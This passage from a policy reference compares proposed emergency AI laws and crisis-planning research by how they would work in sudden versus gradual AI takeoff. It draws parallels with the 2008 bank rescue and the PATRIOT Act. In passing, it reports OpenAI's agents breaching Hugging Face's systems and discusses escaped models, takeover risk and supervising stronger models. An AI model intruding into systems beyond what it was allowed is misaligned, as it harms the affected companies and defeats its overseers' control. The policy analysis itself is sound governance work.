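By 28 September, the proposal had grown to 110 pages and 45 sections, according to the legal publisher CCH. Leaders of both parties supported it, but the House rejected it the next day by 228 votes to 205. The S&P 500 share index fell 8.8%, erasing more than $1 trillion in market value. On 3 October, the House passed an amended version by 263 to 171, and President George W. Bush signed it the same day as the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act.

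Most of the negotiation was about limits on executive pay and what taxpayers would get if the rescued companies recovered. Congress also created a special inspector general and an oversight panel, and held back half the money until a later vote. The Treasury had asked for almost no oversight, and Swagel thinks Congress reacted by adding more than it otherwise would have. Advocates drafting an emergency AI law could avoid that reaction by including court review and reports to Congress from the start.

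### How the Treasury used the money

Paulson meant to buy bad assets, but the plan was too slow. Banks held more than 20,000 kinds of mortgage-backed security, and advisers told the Treasury that it probably couldn't run even small test auctions until December. Meanwhile, the Dow Jones share index fell 18% in the week after the law passed.

The Treasury switched to the memo's third option. Staff took four days to finish the terms for buying stakes in banks, and the Treasury announced the programme on 14 October, 11 days after the law passed. According to McCormick, the Treasury eventually put about $245 billion into more than 700 financial institutions. Ten months after Congress created the fund, the Treasury had still not used it to buy troubled assets from banks.

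The law permitted the switch because it defined "troubled assets" broadly. Besides mortgages, the term covered any financial instrument that the secretary considered necessary to buy for financial stability, after consulting the Federal Reserve's chairman. Jester and colleagues had doubted the original plan and wanted that flexibility.

Swagel denies that the original plan was a trick and says Paulson changed his mind as the crisis deepened. But he also says no House Republican would have voted for a proposal to buy stakes in banks. Congress therefore approved a power that many members would have rejected if they had known how the Treasury would use it. These accounts come from officials defending their own decisions, and Swagel admits this about his own, but the dates and votes are on record.

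An emergency AI law would involve the same trade-off. A law that only let officials switch off models that customers use would be useless against a dangerous training run, but officials allowed to do whatever they thought necessary might use the law in ways legislators never considered. The FRONTIER Act allows fairly broad orders that expire after 45 or 90 days, which seems better than trying to predict the exact crisis.

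### What preparation saved

Because of the memo, officials already knew their options in September and had discussed them with the Federal Reserve. When one option looked too slow, they had another. This preparation probably saved days rather than weeks, since a three-page bill takes little time to write and staff still had to work out most of the terms for buying bank stakes in October. Even with the memo, officials had to settle with Congress how much oversight there would be and win enough votes, and 13 days passed between the proposal and the law.

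A smaller law passed that summer may have been better preparation. On 13 July, Paulson asked Congress for emergency powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies close to failing. President Bush signed the law 17 days later. It let the companies' regulator take control of them without consulting Congress again, and the regulator did so on 7 September, a week before Lehman failed. Swagel writes that nobody had expected to use the power so soon.

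Advocates could follow that example by pressing for emergency powers after a moderate AI incident. The powers would then already be in force if a sudden takeoff began.

### The USA PATRIOT Act

An emergency can also help legislators pass measures they had not acted on before. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the 11 September attacks. Some of its surveillance provisions predated the attacks. In 2000, for example, senators had proposed letting a single court order authorize tracing communications nationwide. The House passed the final bill by 357 to 66 the day after its introduction, so few members could have studied it closely, and the Senate passed it by 98 to 1.

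Congress set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006, it made 14 of them permanent and extended the other two, which it kept renewing until they lapsed in March 2020. The expiry dates forced Congress to vote but rarely ended a power.

Later reviews of the PATRIOT Act were mixed. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that the Act's provisions on sharing information between agencies appeared beneficial on balance. In 2007, the Justice Department's inspector general found serious misuse of national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand records without a judge's approval. The Act had made these letters easier to issue, and that change had no expiry date.

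In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, examined the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which the government had justified under one of the two provisions that Congress kept renewing. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the collection had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. It also concluded that the law did not authorise the collection. The public learned of the collection only in 2013, after Congress had renewed the provision several times.

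An expiry date is a weak safeguard if officials can keep their use of a power secret. A reserve AI law could require a public report on every order before Congress votes on renewal, omitting only the most sensitive technical details. Advocates would find it much easier to agree on such limits before an attack than in the weeks after one. The difficulty of reaching agreement during a crisis also delayed the limits on governors' powers in the pandemic.

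### The AI Kill Switch Act was ready before the breach

The AI Kill Switch Act is a recent example of a draft that was ready before a shock. The text published by the US House of Representatives is stamped 13 July 2026. OpenAI's agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems around that date, but Hugging Face first disclosed an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI first said that its agents were responsible on 21 July. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July.

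The sponsors could therefore offer a complete bill within two days, while the breach was still in the news. The Straits Times' *AI 'kill switch' Bill floated by US House lawmakers* reported that the bill came days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*, the sponsors also cited the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. They may have planned to introduce the bill that week anyway, so the dates don't prove that the breach brought it forward.

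The bill was drafted before the breach that its sponsors used to promote it, and might not cover that breach because of its testing exclusion. The sponsors had two days after OpenAI's announcement to change the exclusion but left it in. Advocates who hold a draft in reserve should expect to revise it when the shock comes, even if that means losing a few days of attention.

The draft has not produced a law either. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still in committee.

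| Law | Starting point | Enacted | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks on 11 September 2001 | 26 October 2001 | 45 |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac rescue | Paulson's request on 13 July 2008 | 30 July 2008 | 17 |
| Bank rescue | Lehman's failure on 15 September 2008 | 3 October 2008 | 18 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 | Not enacted by 26 November 2026 | 128 so far |

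The first three laws passed unusually fast and had the support of the president and congressional leaders. Most bills introduced after a shock never pass. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody and did not threaten the economy, so legislators felt less pressure to act.

A sudden takeoff might not create that pressure in time. Everyone could see the 2001 attacks, but Swagel recalls how hard it was in September 2008 to explain a credit crisis to people who had not yet felt it. An acceleration visible only to an AI company's staff would be even harder to explain.

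### When a reserve draft is worth writing

Writing a draft takes little work. Two officials wrote the 2008 memo in about a month with help from colleagues, and a few lawyers could do the same for an AI law. They could prepare one version for an escaped model and another for a rapid acceleration inside a company. They could also draft the regulations in advance, which might save much of the 90 days that the Kill Switch Act allows for its first rules.

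Drafts also go out of date. Any computing threshold would need lowering as algorithms improved, and the official named in the draft might no longer have the right staff. Someone would have to revise the draft perhaps once a year. They would also have to keep a few legislators familiar with it, because it might be of little use in a crisis if its supporters had left Congress.

Another risk is that advocates treat a reserve draft as a substitute for passing a law. If a bill has a reasonable chance now, holding it back only delays it. A reserve makes more sense for measures that legislators would reject today, such as a temporary halt to all large training runs. Publishing the draft early would give critics time to find its flaws, though it would also give opponents time to organise. The experience of the PATRIOT Act suggests that early publication is still worthwhile, because a crisis leaves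 so little time for criticism.

### When the crisis is shorter than the bill

Suppose a takeoff lasts six weeks and the first clear warning comes after two. If Congress matched the 18 days of the bank rescue, officials would have ten days left to use the new power. If the warning came after one week and the takeoff lasted only three, the takeoff would be over before the bill passed. Even in the longer case, one failed vote like the House's in September 2008 could use up four of the ten days.

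Until Congress acted in 2008, officials depended on powers they already had. The Federal Reserve made an emergency loan to the insurer AIG on 16 September, and three days later the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, from which investors had been withdrawing billions. Paulson and Bernanke said they had no legal authority to save Lehman, which was insolvent, and no bill could have passed over the weekend before it failed.

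For AI, existing powers include the export controls that the Commerce Department used to restrict access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Those controls can keep a model from foreign users, but they would do little to restrict a model that an American company used only in the United States, with American staff, to build the model's successor.

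## How the cases compare on speed, coverage and dependence

If a sudden takeoff had begun on 1 December 2026, governments could have used only two of the eight measures compared below: California's reporting law (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act. People usually class both as measures for a gradual takeoff. None of the proposals for emergency powers had become law by then.

In the table, lead time runs from the first proposal to the date the measure took effect, or to 1 December 2026 for measures not in effect by then. Entries marked "est." are estimates, mostly from the worked examples in earlier sections. The last two columns are judgements that assume the measure and everything it needs are in place when takeoff begins.

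| Measure | Lead time so far | Response time | Covers internal use? | What must already exist | Use in a sudden takeoff | Use in a gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act | 4 months, not law | About 20 days (est.) | Unclear | Rules, and evidence of an incident outside testing | High if an incident triggers it | Moderate |
| UK data-centre clause, Lords version | Government refused it after about 4 months | Days (est.) | Yes, by closing the data centre | Regulations, shutdown equipment, drills | Low to moderate, as most developers are abroad | Moderate |
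| Anthropic's testing framework | 6 months, not law | Weeks to months (est.) | Reports only | An agency, evaluators, trusted tests | Moderate | High |
| Sanders–Casar pause | 2 months, not law | Near zero for new training runs (est.) | Unclear | A way to find large training runs | High | Low, as it also delays useful systems |
| Hawley–Murphy liability bill | 2 months, not law | About 3 years for a judgment, days for an injunction (est.) | Probably, for hacking | Evidence, and a developer that can pay | Low, except for injunctions | High |
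| EU AI Act, with its Code and standards | 5 years, 3 months to enforcement | Over 108 days (est.) | Disputed | Standards, and staff to enforce them | Low, except for protections already in use | High |
| California's SB 53 | Just under 2 years, counting SB 1047 | 15 days to report, no power to stop a model | Yes | Monitoring, and an official who can act on reports | Low by itself | Moderate |
| FRONTIER Act | 4 months, not law | About 5 days after a verifier's decision (est.) | Yes | Reports, licensed verifiers | High | High, if states can still pass stricter laws |

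The lead times are not directly comparable because the European and Californian figures are final, while those for the American bills are still growing, and most bills never pass. An emergency power may look quick to obtain only because its campaign began recently. Crowell & Moring expect bipartisan interest to create some openings in the new Congress, but say divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

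### Where the usual labels mislead

Shutdown powers seem suited to a sudden takeoff because an order can take effect in days, but they help only if the law covers the model. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an event identical to the Hugging Face breach would not appear to trigger the AI Kill Switch Act, because of the act's exclusion for testing. A developer could gain weeks by arguing that the exclusion applies, even if it eventually lost.

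Only three of the eight measures clearly cover models used internally. Of those three, only SB 53 is in force, and it gives California no power to stop those models. Advocates who expect a sudden takeoff may therefore gain more from widening a shutdown bill to cover internal use than from speeding up its orders by a few days.

Licensing is limited instead by the time needed to build an agency. If the agency were ready in 2031, it would be too late for a six-month takeoff in 2028, but in place for one in 2033 and for most of a ten-year takeoff that began in 2028. Of these three cases, licensing fails only when takeoff is both soon and sudden, so its value depends on timelines as well as takeoff speed.

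An emergency power that took until 2031 to pass would fail in the same case. The advantage of an emergency power is that officials have less to build once it becomes law.

Some measures that people associate with a gradual takeoff, such as injunctions and security standards already in use, can take effect sooner than expected. But most of the benefits of liability and standards take years to appear.

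### How the measures depend on one another

Officials can use reports as evidence for an order, and auditors can check companies against standards. The FRONTIER Act combines several measures and shows both links. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer's safety plan must explain how it incorporates widely accepted national, international and industry methods. A standard written in Europe could become part of an American company's plan, and the company's yearly auditor would check whether the company had kept to it.

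Agreed methods would affect emergency orders too. If the Secretary has published methods for judging a risk, the Secretary must use them in a technical assessment before issuing a final order. Without published methods, no assessment is required, but the order might be harder to defend in court. In either case, the Secretary can issue a provisional order first, which gives officials up to 45 days to finish the work.

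The verifier would send ordinary reports at least every six months, so one might arrive only as a six-month takeoff ended. However, if the verifier concluded that new capabilities had invalidated an earlier finding, it would have seven days to send a supplementary report and would have to say whether the problem threatened an imminent catastrophe. The Secretary could therefore get a warning in time if the verifier noticed the change.

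Only the largest developers would need a verifier. If a smaller company had a dangerous model, the Secretary would depend mainly on the company's own reports or on an employee who spoke up. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft that the bill grew from included whistleblower protections for employees. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no such section. Adding one would strengthen the emergency power as well as protect staff.

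State attorneys general could ask to receive incident reports and verifiers' referrals. They could then go to court to enforce the bill's reporting and verification duties, even if the Secretary did nothing. But the bill would weaken liability by protecting licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury. That protection may encourage firms to become verifiers, but it would prevent victims from suing them for ordinary carelessness.

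A simple calculation shows why these links matter. Suppose five things must go right for a shutdown to work:

- The developer notices the danger.
- It tells officials.
- The law covers the model.
- Officials issue an order in time.
- The developer obeys.

If each of the five steps has an independent 80% chance of happening, all five happen about 33% of the time. Adding a verifier who independently has the same chance of noticing the danger would raise the chance of the first step from 80% to 96%, and the chance of all five to 39%. If the law doesn't cover the model, the chance of all five is zero, however likely the other steps are. These probabilities are invented, but they show that another monitoring rule can be worth less than an amendment that fills a gap in coverage.

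In a gradual takeoff, legislators can discover a missing step when a small incident goes badly and add it before the next one. In a sudden takeoff, they probably have to identify it in advance.

### Planning without a forecast

Governments often prepare for emergencies by ranking risks according to likelihood and harm. That works poorly under *deep uncertainty*, when experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on which events to consider. Britain put pandemic influenza at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but it did not plan for a disease like COVID-19, which people can spread without having symptoms. Takeoff speed presents a similar problem, since a government could prepare carefully for the takeoff it thinks most likely and get a different one.

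An alternative is to imagine many different crises and look for abilities that would help in most of them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports a small pilot of this approach using four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

For each class, the researchers chose three yes-or-no features and looked for a scenario to fit each combination. In the loss-of-control class, the features were whether access to the AI was concentrated, whether the harm was tangible, and whether recursive self-improvement had occurred. Three features give eight combinations, so the four classes could have produced 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. The researchers aimed for variety rather than likelihood, but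 when several scenarios fitted a combination, they chose the most severe.

They then listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off a model that people are already using. Every assessment began with three yes-or-no gates:

- **Applicable:** the scenario creates a need for the capability.
- **Deployable:** a generally competent government could improvise it in time, without special preparation.
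- **Necessary:** it has no realistic substitute, so the response fails without it or without other measures that depend on it.

Two three-point scales followed, one for effectiveness and one for harmful side effects. The researchers didn't combine these ratings into a single score. They applied five decision rules, each representing something a government might care about:

| Decision rule | What counts in a scenario |
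|---|---|
| No-regret | The capability helps at least partly, and its side effects are not severe |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, and its side effects are not severe |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no substitute |
| Worst-case | The same as load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human survival |

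Suppose switching off a widely used model would end a crisis but disrupt hospitals for a week, and a rater considers that disruption significant but not severe. The shutdown would pass the first two rules and fail the third. The pilot ranked each capability by the share of scenarios in which it passed.

### What the pilot found

Mobilising the right institutions at home and acting jointly with other countries, both forms of coordination, led under nearly every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which institutional mobilisation passed in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off deployed models rose to 32%, the highest share. With 28 scenarios, those figures would be about one scenario and nine.

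Coordination therefore seems useful in more crises than containment, but it is rarely enough to end one, whereas containment can decide the outcome when it is needed. A government with only one of them would be poorly prepared. Agreeing in advance who is in charge won't stop a model if nobody has the power or equipment to do so. Without that agreement, a shutdown power may go unused while departments argue over who should act.

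That argument could easily happen in Washington if Congress passed both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act without saying which department leads, since the two bills give similar powers to different departments.

In some of the pilot's loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute. Mengesha and colleagues infer that one gap could make the whole response fail, and that a government with only some of the capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". The count supports the idea that emergency measures depend heavily on one another, but it partly reflects the definition of "necessary". A capability for detecting danger can count as necessary because containment depends on it, so the method builds in some of the measured dependence. Twelve is also the highest count for any scenario, and biological scenarios had far lower counts. A partial response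 that stopped half the copies of a dangerous model could still save lives.

The pilot also suggests that governments would struggle to improvise. Twelve of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation before the crisis. The paper puts the gap between what governments would need and what they could improvise at 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks, where existing institutions could handle more of the response.

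None of the capabilities rated for one scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", was indispensable or decisive. The researchers say that either their list of capabilities has a gap or the problem isn't one for emergency response. Judging by its title, the scenario resembles the case of the obedient model that speeds up its developer's research, which most of the laws in the first table would also miss.

### How far the results apply to takeoff speed

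The researchers say they consider the specific ranking tentative, with good reason. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and assigned the ratings themselves. They gave every scenario equal weight, so adding five more cyberattack scenarios could change the order. Only seven scenarios threatened human survival, so the worst-case results rest on especially little evidence.

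The scenarios also suit a sudden takeoff better than a gradual one. The researchers compared them with five possible versions of 2030 from the UK Government Office for Science. Every scenario fitted at least two versions, but only 14% fitted the one called "Slow Burn". This seriously limits their use for choosing measures that must work at either speed, because a capability could rank highly across the collection without helping much in a gradual takeoff.

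The improvisation results have the same bias. A capability passed the "deployable" gate only if a government could improvise it within the scenario's timescale. In a ten-year takeoff, officials might build several of the missing capabilities after the first warning, so they would have less need to prepare beforehand.

Even so, the case for some cheap coordination doesn't depend much on the exact ranking. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking the government's working relationships with AI companies and allies. Both steps would cost little, and knowing whom to call would probably help officials at any takeoff speed.

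Congress is already discussing parts of this. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register and name three contacts for official inquiries, starting a year after enactment. In November, House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus will use members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community to assess causes and inform Congress. It could help legislators understand an incident before they vote on a response, though it can't order a company to do anything.

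The pilot provides much less guidance on liability or technical standards, because it rated what governments could do during an acute crisis. It didn't measure how long a law takes to pass or how a company behaves when it expects a lawsuit in five years. It also can't show how much effort each measure deserves, since it counts the scenarios in which each capability helps but doesn't compare what the capabilities cost to obtain.

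A larger version could vary the length of takeoff by pairing each six-month scenario with a ten-year one. Experts outside the team could rate all 65 capabilities in both. If coordination still ranked near the top in the slower scenarios, there would be much stronger evidence that it is useful at either speed.

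## Arguments over which kind of policy deserves more advocacy

Advocates for stricter AI rules disagree about which measures to push hardest. Some favour emergency measures for a sudden takeoff, while others think the case for prioritising these is weaker than it seems. A third group prefers low-regret measures, and a fourth wants mild rules first and binding ones later. Most of them are arguing about timelines, and only some of their reasons also apply to takeoff speed.

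Much of the dispute is about *leverage*, or how much a unit of effort changes the outcome if a particular scenario occurs. High leverage can outweigh low probability. If a sudden takeoff has a 20% chance and a gradual one 80%, an hour spent preparing for the sudden one is still worth more if it would do over four times as much good in its scenario as an hour spent on the gradual one would do in its own.

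### The case for preparing for a sudden takeoff first

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks most people should focus on short timelines. In a reply to the essay *Broad Timelines*, he gives about a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated in under two and a half years, and 50% in under five. He also thinks effort has more leverage in those scenarios because few people are working on them, the danger is greater, and plans can be more specific since the world will have changed less.

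Advocacy can reduce risk more when there is more risk to reduce. If disaster has a 30% chance in a sudden takeoff and a 3% chance in a gradual one, even perfect advocacy could remove only three percentage points of risk in the gradual case. But advocacy doesn't always achieve the most in the riskiest scenario. If a takeoff began next month, the danger might be extreme, but a campaign for a new law would not reduce it.

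Another argument is that preparing for an early takeoff preserves *option value*, the benefit of being able to change course later. Advocates who prepare for an early takeoff can turn to slower projects if it doesn't come, but those who prepare for a late one can't recover the lost time if it comes early. Greenblatt adds that work aimed at short timelines tends to be useful on longer ones too, and that the reverse is less often true.

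The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, makes a similar argument for an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions governments would need to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its technical governance team wants governments to build the switch and eventually use it, in a halt that could last decades. But the team thinks people who reject the halt should still accept that "humanity should be able to stop AI development in a coordinated fashion". The monitoring involved could also help governments deal with terrorism and other security threats.

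MIRI's team admits that the switch would be hard to build and is not a complete strategy. But supporting the switch doesn't require a decision to stop, which should make it easier to support. A legislator who thinks a sudden takeoff is unlikely might still vote to build it, much as a town buys a fire engine without expecting a fire that year.

These arguments change when the question is how long takeoff lasts rather than when it starts.

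| Argument | If AI arrives soon | If takeoff is sudden, whenever it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Few governments have prepared | Weaker, since a takeoff in 2045 would leave 19 years to prepare |
| Predictability | Today's companies and politicians will probably still matter | Fails if takeoff starts late |
| Risk | Researchers have had less time to make AI safe | Holds, because people have less time to notice and correct mistakes |
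| Option value | Each year without a takeoff is evidence for longer timelines | Stronger in one way, but waiting reveals little about speed |

The option-value argument favours emergency measures, because advocates who prepare for the wrong kind of takeoff have time to correct the mistake only if the takeoff is gradual. Suppose they prepare only for a sudden takeoff, and it takes ten years instead. If they start a four-year campaign for a liability law in the first year, the law is in force for the last six. If they had prepared only for a gradual takeoff and it took six months, they would not have had time to change their plans.

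However, because of this delay, companies could go through most of the takeoff without knowing what courts expected of them. If the first lawsuit under the new law took three years, there would be no judgment until year seven.

The best reply to the whole case is the timing test, because advocates may have little influence over a dangerous and neglected scenario if no law could pass before it ends. A sudden takeoff that starts later leaves time for a law, but by then the problem may be less neglected. Advocates who expect a takeoff to be soon and sudden should therefore prefer requests that officials can carry out quickly, such as using existing powers or amending a bill already under consideration.

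### Forethought's doubts about short timelines

Forethought, whose researchers also wrote about the intelligence explosion, challenged the leverage argument in January. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates by which AI research and development might be fully automated: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It separates two ways of doing good:

- *Takeover impact* is the reduction in the chance that AI seizes control, multiplied by how good the future would be if it didn't.
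- *Trajectory impact* is the improvement in that future, multiplied by the chance that humanity avoids an AI takeover and gets to enjoy it.

People who favour focusing on short timelines usually discuss how much they would reduce risk, but not the value of what they would save. Two Forethought researchers, Mia and Will, each tried to estimate that value by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe happens, that people with good enough values have influence, and that society then avoids locking in serious mistakes.

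| Value of the future without an AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia's estimate | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Will's estimate | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

On Mia's numbers, preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth 29% more than preventing one in 2027, and on Will's it is worth 54% more. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in 2035 would therefore need to cut it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in 2027 to do as much good. (Mia's 2045 figure looks slightly low, since the four probabilities given for that year multiply to about 0.16.)

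Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now may well meet that threshold, so they should focus on short timelines. It gives funders different advice, because new organisations need time to hire and train people before they can spend large sums well. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate, its resources would grow to between two and six times their current size over eight years. For people trying to improve the future rather than prevent a takeover, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on the longest timelines.

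The numbers are very rough. Mia and Will describe several as guesses, and say they could have ranked the 2027 future first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They consider the method more important than the results.

Some of the reasoning applies directly to takeoff speed. Forethought expects a faster takeoff to increase the risk of AI takeover, partly because developers plan to use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones, which is harder if capabilities jump. It also expects a faster takeoff to make extreme concentration of power more likely, which lowers the value of the future. The higher takeover risk raises the leverage of emergency measures, while the lower value of the future reduces it. The main reason 2045 scores badly is that China would have more influence by then, which depends on the date rather than the speed of takeoff.

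Forethought also gives two reasons to expect late takeoffs to be slower. The quickest ways for AI to improve itself, such as better software, are likely to be automated before slower ones, such as building chip factories. And if each improvement is hard to find, AI will take longer to reach human level and to go far beyond it. If so, a sudden takeoff is most likely to happen soon, when advocates have the least time to get a law into force.

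The distinction between the two kinds of impact matters especially for shutdown powers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is 80% and the future would then be worth 0.21, for an expected value of 0.168. An emergency power with no end date raises the chance to 82%, but makes it easier for a president to abuse AI and so lowers the value to 0.20. The expected value falls to 0.164, so the power does more harm than good. The example shows why even someone worried mainly about AI takeover should care about court review and expiry dates.

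Greenblatt says that, of the opposing arguments, he is most sympathetic to the one about improving the future. He doesn't currently accept that this work should get a large share of effort or that it has more leverage on longer timelines, but he is very uncertain about both.

### Resilience if AI spreads slowly

Other sceptics doubt that anything sudden will happen outside the laboratory. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society slowly, as earlier technologies did. If they are right, most harms will arise gradually as people use AI, and policy should help society withstand them.

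Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, take a faster takeoff seriously, and they also give the clearest list of what resilience would involve. Their paper, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, defines resilience as the ability to withstand and recover from major disruptions caused by AI. For cybersecurity, it proposes a three-year national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source software, and using AI to rewrite insecure code that critical systems depend on. For biosecurity, it proposes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling respirators and medicines, and spending $80 million a year on detecting new pathogens early.

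Resilience works against models that American officials can't switch off. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese and open-weight models (those anyone can download) trail the best American ones by about eight months. They also estimate that AI's hacking ability doubles roughly every five months, which means it about triples in eight. Defenders who get the best American models early therefore have a real but temporary advantage. That advantage could be much larger in a sudden takeoff, but only if the leading developer shared its newest model with defenders instead of keeping it for research.

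Slow diffusion is weaker evidence against a sudden takeoff than it may seem, because a developer can use a new model in its own research before customers adopt it. Patching hospital software would reduce the damage an escaped model could do, but it would not slow the research that produces such models.

MIRI's team also doubts that defence can keep up, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to attack with than to defend against. Fist and colleagues largely agree about biology, because attackers mostly lack information and practical know-how, which AI can supply, while defenders need factories, equipment and medicines. They conclude that governments should start building defences now, although they note that the measured help AI gave novices was not significant as of mid-2025.

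Prioritising resilience makes sense at either takeoff speed. Respirators already in a warehouse help on the first day of an outbreak, however quickly AI is improving, but a factory that takes three years to build is no use in a six-month takeoff unless construction began earlier. Resilience work is also more useful than a shutdown power when it only partly succeeds. If takeoff interrupts a programme to patch software flaws halfway through, half the flaws have still been fixed, whereas a shutdown order that doesn't cover the dangerous model does nothing to stop it.

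### Do low-regret measures serve both cases?

Resilience is one of seven areas on IFP's list, which ranges from company disclosures to talks with China. The full report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), came out on 6 August. It responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development.

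To make their list, a measure has to:

- target only AI development that could cause serious, irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, says the ideas would give governments more options, which fairly describes most of the list. But the third test is whether a measure is worthwhile if automated research never takes off. That differs from whether it works in both a six-month and a ten-year takeoff, and some items meet only one of these conditions.

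| Proposal | Sudden takeoff | Gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation 184 staff and at least $84 million a year | Useful if the staff are hired and inside companies before it starts | Useful, and Congress can expand it |
| Develop ways to verify what AI chips are doing | Useful only if the technology is ready | Useful, since it would make agreements easier to enforce |
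| Stockpile medicines and respirators | Useful once in place | Useful |
| Build more power plants and transmission lines | Little use if it starts soon, because new lines take about ten years | Could preserve America's lead, but also supplies more computing power |
| Tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Could give the US more time to slow down | Uncertain, because China has time to build its own supply |

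Most of the useful items must therefore be finished before a sudden takeoff starts. Verification is furthest from ready. Fist and colleagues write that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on it, and they call for prizes, shared test hardware and a pilot data centre. Governments could wait for the results in a gradual takeoff, but in a sudden one they might have to rely on spies and satellites to check an agreement. That is why the list also includes having intelligence agencies track foreign computing power.

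Fist and colleagues also support the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, which could address a case most of the laws in this reference miss, that of an obedient model that speeds up its developer's research. The bill would require developers to report an internal model that had shown it could materially accelerate AI research. But it covers ability shown "when unprompted", so a model that did the research because its developer asked it to might not count. Advocates who expect a sudden takeoff could ask Congress to delete that phrase.

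The harder disagreement is about China. Fist and colleagues believe that tighter controls, better protection against theft and action against copying could extend America's lead from about eight months to more than two years. In a sudden takeoff, a US developer with an eight-month lead could pause for six months and still be slightly ahead, but a two-year lead would give it much more time to fix a problem.

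Nick Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures, is unsure whether such controls help or harm. A larger lead might lead China to negotiate, but it might also persuade the US that it could win a race and didn't need a deal. Chip controls also encourage smuggling, which makes any later agreement harder to verify. Marsh is also unsure about highly secure data centres, which IFP wants the government to prototype. They would make models harder to steal, but could also make it easier for a company to hide a rapid acceleration. When one careful writer calls a measure low-regret and another thinks it might backfire, that label needs a supporting argument.

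Marsh is confident about only a few proposals. He would create a small, two-year joint committee of Congress with its own expert staff and the power to compel testimony from AI companies. He would also build a registry of where advanced chips are and who owns them. The committee would have stronger powers than the caucus that House members formed in November, and the registry could help officials find the large training runs that a pause would have to stop.

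His third proposal is a kit that would convert a data centre to run approved models but not train new ones. Companies could keep serving customers, so they would have less reason to fight the restriction than if officials unplugged their chips. The kit would also cover training, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not clearly do. But approved models could still read papers, write code and propose experiments for the next model, so the kit would slow an intelligence explosion without removing everything that contributes to it. Installing the kit would take a few thousand trained people, and nobody could recruit them during a six-month takeoff.

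Marsh's larger aim is an international agreement to slow AI development, a plan he also calls "ten year takeoff". If it worked, a takeoff that might have been sudden would become gradual, and slower measures such as liability and standards would have time to work. Advocates of those measures therefore have a reason to support verification technology, even though it does not advance their own bills.

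The main objection to low-regret lists is that they leave out the difficult choices. None of IFP's 23 items would give an official the power to stop a model. IFP wants thresholds that would trigger moving staff and chips from risky research to safety work, but it doesn't ask companies or the government to commit to acting on them. The omission is partly deliberate, given the test about misuse, but it could leave officials well informed and unable to act in a sudden takeoff.

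### Asking for transparency first

Amodei responds to uncertainty by asking for different policies at different times. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, companies could see that AI might become dangerous, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real risks. So he and his company, Anthropic, first supported transparency laws, expecting the information to help legislators write precise rules later. He says the risks are now clear enough for the second step, which is why Anthropic proposed compulsory testing in June. He can imagine a third, stricter step if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but doesn't want to take it yet.

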